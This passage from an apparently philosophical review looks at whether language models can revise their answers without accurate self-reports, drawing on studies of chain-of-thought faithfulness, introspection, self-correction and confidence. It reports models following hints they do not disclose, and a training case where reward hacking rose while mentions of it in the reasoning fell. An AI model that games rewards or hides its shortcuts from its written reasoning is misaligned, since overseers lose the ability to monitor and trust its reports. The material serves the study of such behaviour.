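Training can make such omissions more likely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made the model follow wrong hints more often, but it still seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method made it mention them substantially more often.

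*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. It also cites work showing that models sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026) tested eleven models with hints they had to decode, for example by doing arithmetic. The models tended to decode the hints openly, even when they could have done so silently. This is encouraging, but nobody had told the models to hide their reasoning. The result also doesn't overturn the earlier figure, because these hints took some work to use, unlike a remark that gives the answer.

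### Which self-reports the evidence supports

| What the model reports | Models with positive results | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| A simple property of the answer it would give | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o after training; several newer models, on average, without it | Fairly good for short answers. It fails for long ones, and there is no advantage in predicting whether pressure will change an answer. |
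| That something has altered its activations | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 3 27B | Good under favourable conditions, but some models may register only that something is unusual. Ferrara's eight smaller models failed. |
| Where the alteration is | Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 3 32B | Good when researchers choose the conditions carefully. |
| Which concept researchers injected | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Gemma 3 27B | Limited. The best models named it in about a fifth to a third of trials, and others mostly guessed. |
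| How or why it reached an answer | None reliably | Poor, unless the written reasoning is itself needed to reach the answer. |

None of these experiments tested the newest commercial models. Success in one row also doesn't imply success in another. The last row matters most for critical reasoning, because a model can't find out that its answer rested on a bad hint just by knowing what it would answer or by detecting a disturbance in its activations.

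## Whether language models can revise their answers without accurate self-reports

A model might drop an answer after learning that the hint behind it was wrong, even if it can't report that it relied on the hint. Maier's participants similarly used a hint to work out how to tie two cords together, though most of them never mentioned it. If models revise well while describing their own reasoning poorly, they resemble Kornblith's reason-responsive thinkers more than Burge's critical reasoners. Researchers can also change a model's reports and see whether its revisions change too, a more direct test than psychologists can run on people.

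### What would show that the two abilities are separate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with access to a reference book, and 50 of its answers depend on the book. Researchers can identify those 50 by asking the same questions without the book. They then ask the model which answers depended on it. In a separate conversation, they tell the model that the book is full of mistakes and let it answer again. The model's reports are accurate if they pick out those 50 answers. It revises well if it reconsiders those 50 and leaves the rest alone.

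| Result | What it would suggest | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Good revision, poor reports | Revising doesn't require accurate reports. | Reporting may just be harder, or the model may keep back what it could report. |
| Good reports, poor revision | Accurate reports aren't enough for good revision. | The model may have no better answer to give. |
| An intervention changes the reports but not the revisions, or the reverse | The two abilities rely on partly different mechanisms. | The test of the unchanged ability may be too easy to reveal any damage. |

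A language model may revise its answers well but report on itself badly simply because reporting is harder. A pupil who can multiply 6 by 7 but not 36 by 47 doesn't have two talents for arithmetic. Similarly, if revising takes 50 points of some general ability and reporting takes 80, a model with 60 points will revise well and report badly. With more training it will reach 80 and seem to acquire a new ability, though only its general ability has grown.

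Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, such as one patient who can write but no longer read and another who can read but no longer write. If reading were just harder than writing, nobody would lose only the ability to write. The equivalent for models would be one model that revises its answers well but gives inaccurate self-reports, and another that does the opposite. An intervention that made a model's self-reports better and its revisions worse would be equally good evidence.

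The reports also have to be about the same thing as the revisions, because models don't seem to have one general ability to describe themselves. Naphade and colleagues found that models that did well on one self-prediction task didn't reliably do well on others. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of ten models at predicting a particular word of its own answer, but it did much worse than Grok 4.1 Fast at identifying which of several similar questions had produced one of its own answers.

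Burge could accept that a model revises its answers well but gives inaccurate self-reports, since he thinks ordinary revision doesn't require self-knowledge. The reference book is a harder case for him, because the model has to treat answers differently depending on where they came from. If it reconsidered the right 50 without being able to say which they were, some other process would be doing what he attributes to self-knowledge. For example, the news about the book might weaken each answer in proportion to how much that answer relied on the book.

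### From failed self-correction to frequent self-correction

In 2023, language models rarely revised their answers well. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that models struggled to correct their reasoning when they reviewed their own answers without outside feedback, and that some did worse after the review. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes later work suggesting that models struggled because they couldn't reliably find mistakes, even in the simplest and least ambiguous cases.

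Language models were also too easy to talk out of correct answers. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that models' performance dropped when a user challenged them. The question "Are you sure?" gives hardly any reason to think an answer is wrong, so a model that gives up a correct answer because of it isn't responding well to reasons.

Developers have since trained many models to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared these "thinking" models with others from the same seven families on six benchmarks. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of the thinking models' responses and 3% to 15% of the others'. Thinking models also tested hypotheses and acknowledged uncertainty far more often. But what the researchers coded as confidence calibration was about equally common in both groups. On one set of maths problems, it appeared in around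 two-thirds of responses.

These figures measure how often models correct themselves, not how often those corrections are warranted. As the paper's title indicates, a habit that training makes more common does not necessarily predict success. A model could write "wait, that's wrong" in every response without becoming more accurate.

Whether reconsidering an answer helps seems to depend on the task. *RiskCueBench* (2026) asked models to predict from the start of a video whether something dangerous was about to happen. Models often reconsidered, and their accuracy was 15 to 26 percentage points lower when they did. Some failed to correct a mistaken first impression, while others gave up a correct one after speculating about what might happen. The researchers suggest that the videos didn't contain enough evidence, in which case reflection couldn't have supplied it. Models may also reconsider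 most often on the hardest videos, which would make reconsidering look more harmful than it is.

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) had models work from an abstract version of the task instead of only criticising their first attempt. This reliably improved their answers across five reasoning benchmarks, whereas earlier methods helped little or led models to make unnecessary changes. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested eight models on maths, science and common sense, and reports that structure helps them find where they went wrong.

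The 2023 result therefore no longer holds in general. But these successes don't show that a model needs to know anything about its own states. A model that solves a problem again and gets a better answer is like Ambardekar's detective, who reviewed the evidence and realised that the butler was innocent. Even a model that finds its own mistake may do so by reading its answer as it would read anyone else's. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) used instructions that asked a "critic" to assess a "proposed answer", without mentioning that the same model had written it.

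### What happens when a model sees its own first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models treat an answer differently because it is their own. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model and asked for a final answer. The researchers made up the adviser, chose whether its advice would agree, disagree or be blank, and set its stated accuracy at between 50% and 100%.

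In some trials the model could see its first answer when it made its final choice, and in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". They had already recorded the probabilities the model gave to the two latitudes, so they knew how confident it had been even when it had no record of having answered. Researchers could not do this with people, because people remember what they have just said.

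Gemma 3 12B gave a different final answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer, and in 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With its answer visible and the advice blank, Gemma never changed its answer, but it became more confident despite receiving no new information. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also stuck to answers they could see.

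Gemma considered somewhat how good the advice was, but it gave far too much weight to disagreement. With only two options, an ideal reasoner should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than she is. If she is 80% confident and hears opposing advice that is 70% accurate, her confidence should fall to about 63%, and she should keep her answer. The table compares this standard with what Gemma did when its first answer was hidden.

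| Accuracy of the opposing advice | An ideal reasoner switches if her confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed advice that was no more accurate than a coin toss unless its initial confidence was at least 77%. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice changed it only about 10% more than it should have, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the pattern.

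Some of these switches are not changes of mind. The software picks answers partly at random, so a model that gives one latitude a probability of 60% will sometimes choose the other without having revised anything. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it was answering the question again with new advice rather than reconsidering that answer.

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the visible first answer came from a different model. The bias disappeared. Gemma's final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when it could see the first answer and 31.3% when it couldn't. Gemma also wasn't simply copying what it saw. In a very easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of those trials, but in only 8.8% of trials that showed its real answer.

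Whether Gemma represents an answer as its own therefore affects how it revises, but in this case the effect is harmful. Trouche's participants also judged their own arguments more accurately when they thought the arguments were someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence behind it. Relying on the answer in this way would be sensible for a person who remembered only her conclusion. But Gemma still had whatever knowledge of latitudes it had used the first time, so in effect it counted the same evidence twice.

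### Confidence that controls whether a model answers

Gemma's confidence in its first answer predicted whether it would switch, even when that answer was hidden. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether such confidence controls what models do. GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When the researchers asked the same questions with an added option to decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did.

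The researchers also showed each model its first answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models they analysed, these ratings were a worse guide to whether the answer was right than the model's own probabilities. Yet the ratings helped predict when the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. A report can thus be a rather poor measure of accuracy and still reflect something that affects the model's behaviour.

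To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues found the activation pattern that distinguished Gemma 3 27B's high-confidence trials from its low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted this pattern while it answered. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence they could induce and 7.0% at the highest. The answers it gave were somewhat less accurate at high confidence, 53.7% against 59.2%.

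This shows that the pattern controls whether Gemma answers, but it doesn't quite show that the pattern does so by changing Gemma's confidence. The researchers defined confidence partly by the probability Gemma gave to declining, so adding the pattern may have pushed Gemma directly towards or away from declining. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence, but they measured confidence the same way in that analysis, so it can't rule this out. The prediction from the first round is better evidence, because Gemma couldn't decline then.

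Declining to answer differs from revising an answer, but it resembles what the traveller should do when she discovers that her timetable is last year's. A model with such a signal could withhold a doubtful answer without having to work out what was wrong with it.

### A model that could choose before it could describe its choices

In the studies of confidence, the reports and the behaviour concerned the same answers, but the researchers didn't try to change one without changing the other. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) come closer in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The models saw only pairs of products and the option each character would choose, never a description of the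 preferences. Because the preferences were random, the models couldn't work them out from common sense.

In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each of five features. They compared these reports with the weights that best explained its choices, and compared the choices with the preferences they had tried to teach it.

| Qwen3-32B | Choices match the intended preferences | Reports match the choices |
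|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training (step 1,000) | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later in training (step 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. The model chose well long before it could describe how it chose, and it later learned to describe its choices without being trained to. Smaller models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. In two of them, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the reported weights were negatively correlated with the real ones.

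This result alone is a single dissociation, and producing five numbers at once may simply be harder than choosing between two hotels. In support of that explanation, the 32B model's reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training when the researchers let it write out some reasoning first, though they checked this in only one training run. The early model may have had the information but been unable to put it into numbers in a single step.

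Difficulty is a less plausible explanation for the results of another experiment. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it did not learn to report its preferences accurately. They then trained new versions, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. These versions still chose well, with a correlation of at least 0.75, and their reports were markedly more accurate. Restricting training to fewer layers tends to slow learning, so a general gain in ability is unlikely to explain the improvement. Where in the network the preferences are stored seems to matter, perhaps because the parts that put things into words can use only what earlier layers provide.

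Atkinson and colleagues also looked for signs that accurate reports and choices have a common cause. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its choices accurately. They then estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, the components that mattered most to one task also reproduced much more of the model's behaviour on the other.

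The models' reports thus seem to have become accurate because they came to depend on the same stored preferences as the models' choices. A grounded report requires this dependence. But here the preferences shape the reports, and the early model chose well without this dependence. Burge's argument requires influence in the opposite direction, with a judgement about oneself helping to control what one believes.

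The two groups overlapped, so the method can't reliably classify a single model. An accurate model with a low score might be confabulating descriptions that happen to be true. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters also became an accurate reporter, but its reports didn't lag behind its choices in the same way. The researchers also didn't give any model a reason to change its mind. The study shows that a model can act on a preference before it can report it. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that a model can revise an answer without being able to explain why.

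### Training a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts

During training, models sometimes earn a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which training changed what a model disclosed. The training run was small, was not part of any released model, and put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

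Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the drop in disclosure.

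If the solutions' features fairly measure how often the model hacked, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't disclose in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while disclosed hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most hacks were still visible in the model's reasoning, so the large fall in hacking-related words exaggerates the loss of disclosure.

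The pressure on written reasoning therefore changed what the model disclosed. These figures don't show whether it also affected the hacking itself, or whether the model lost any knowledge of what it was doing. If a shop fined its staff for admitting mistakes, they would admit to fewer but still know about just as many. The case separates behaviour from disclosure, but it doesn't show whether a model can revise its answers without self-knowledge. For anyone who wants to test that, the case mainly shows that training can distort the reports they rely on.

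### Applying the philosophers' positions to models

Burge, Kornblith and Shea developed their views for people and animals, so anyone who wants their verdicts on these experiments has to extrapolate.

A model that rereads its own reasoning looks much like Burge's observer, who knows her own attitudes only as she might know someone else's. Another model could read the same text and judge it the same way. The text may also omit what produced the answer, as unfaithful reasoning traces do. A reasonable judgment about the text may then give the model no reason to change the answer, so the judgment lacks the normative directness that Burge expects of critical reasoning.

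But the comparison isn't exact, because the traveller's diary records a conclusion she has already reached, whereas a model may need its written steps to reach one. When it does, the text is part of its reasoning, so finding a mistake in the text means finding one in the reasoning. The model may also have information that isn't in the text. In Lindsey's experiment, whether Opus 4.1 disowned a planted word depended partly on its earlier activations, which an outside reader wouldn't have. A defender of Burge could compare this with preservative memory, since it carries earlier thinking forward without requiring the model to observe that thinking. Researchers could still fool Opus 4.1 by altering those activations, though Burge might count that as a malfunction rather than brute error.

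Gertler would care less about how the model learned of its answer than about whether its verdict changes that answer. A model that writes that a step is wrong and changes its next answer accordingly is like the deliberative juror, while one that finds the mistake and then repeats the old answer is like the detached juror. On her view, a model could reason critically even if it knew its own answers only by reading them, provided that it had beliefs and that its verdicts directly changed those beliefs on the basis of good reasons.

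On Kornblith's view, none of this matters to whether the model responds to reasons. Lord and Sylvan's definition suggests the stricter test of whether the answer depends on a competence to revise it when the reasons for it stop being sufficient. Gemma 3 12B passes in part, since it switched more often when the opposing advice was more accurate and when it had been less confident. But it also gave up some answers because of worthless advice and kept others because they were its own. Perhaps it is like Freddie, who reasons about the temperature by following a bad rule. Or it may have good rules for latitudes and bad ones for advice. In that case, only some of its revisions would be responses to good reasons, even if they all looked alike.

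Shea's account gets the most direct support from these experiments. The confidence that Kumaran and colleagues measured predicts when a model will withhold an answer, and the model doesn't have to state that confidence first or treat it as a premise. But this is confidence in an answer, whereas the feeling of reliability Shea describes concerns a step from premises to a conclusion. That feeling is also conscious, and nothing in these experiments shows that models are conscious of anything. The experiments support his description of how such a signal works, but not his description of how an inference seems to the thinker.

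The reflectivists would ask whether a model can question its reasons as reasons. Thinking models often write sentences that question their reasons, such as "is that enough to conclude this?" McDowell could reply that the models have only learned what people write at such points. The revisions alone won't settle this, because a model could produce the same revisions by solving the problem again without questioning its reasons.

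### What depends on whether models have beliefs

All these conclusions assume that models have beliefs to revise. If they don't, a model that changes its answer isn't reasoning critically in Burge's sense or believing anything for a reason on Lord and Sylvan's definition. It would be more like Boghossian's alarm system, though far more complicated. It also couldn't be a counterexample to the reflectivists, because their claims are only about rational believers.

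If models do have beliefs, it isn't obvious which of their states are beliefs. Suppose a model gives one of two latitudes a probability of 60%, and the software happens to select the other. If the model's belief is the answer it writes, its belief may change every time someone repeats the question. If its belief is the set of probabilities, the belief stays the same whichever answer is selected, and an accurate report would have to mention the model's uncertainty. Atkinson's models chose washing machines on behalf of Gregor Samsa, so even a correct account of his preferences might count as knowledge of a character rather than self-knowledge.

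Some of the findings don't depend on whether language models have beliefs. Gemma gives too much weight to disagreement even if it believes nothing about latitudes, and Qwen3-32B learned to choose before it could describe its choices. If a system without beliefs can correct its answers without accurate reports about itself, then correcting answers doesn't by itself require such reports. A reflectivist would have to say that believers need self-knowledge for some other reason, such as being answerable for what they think.
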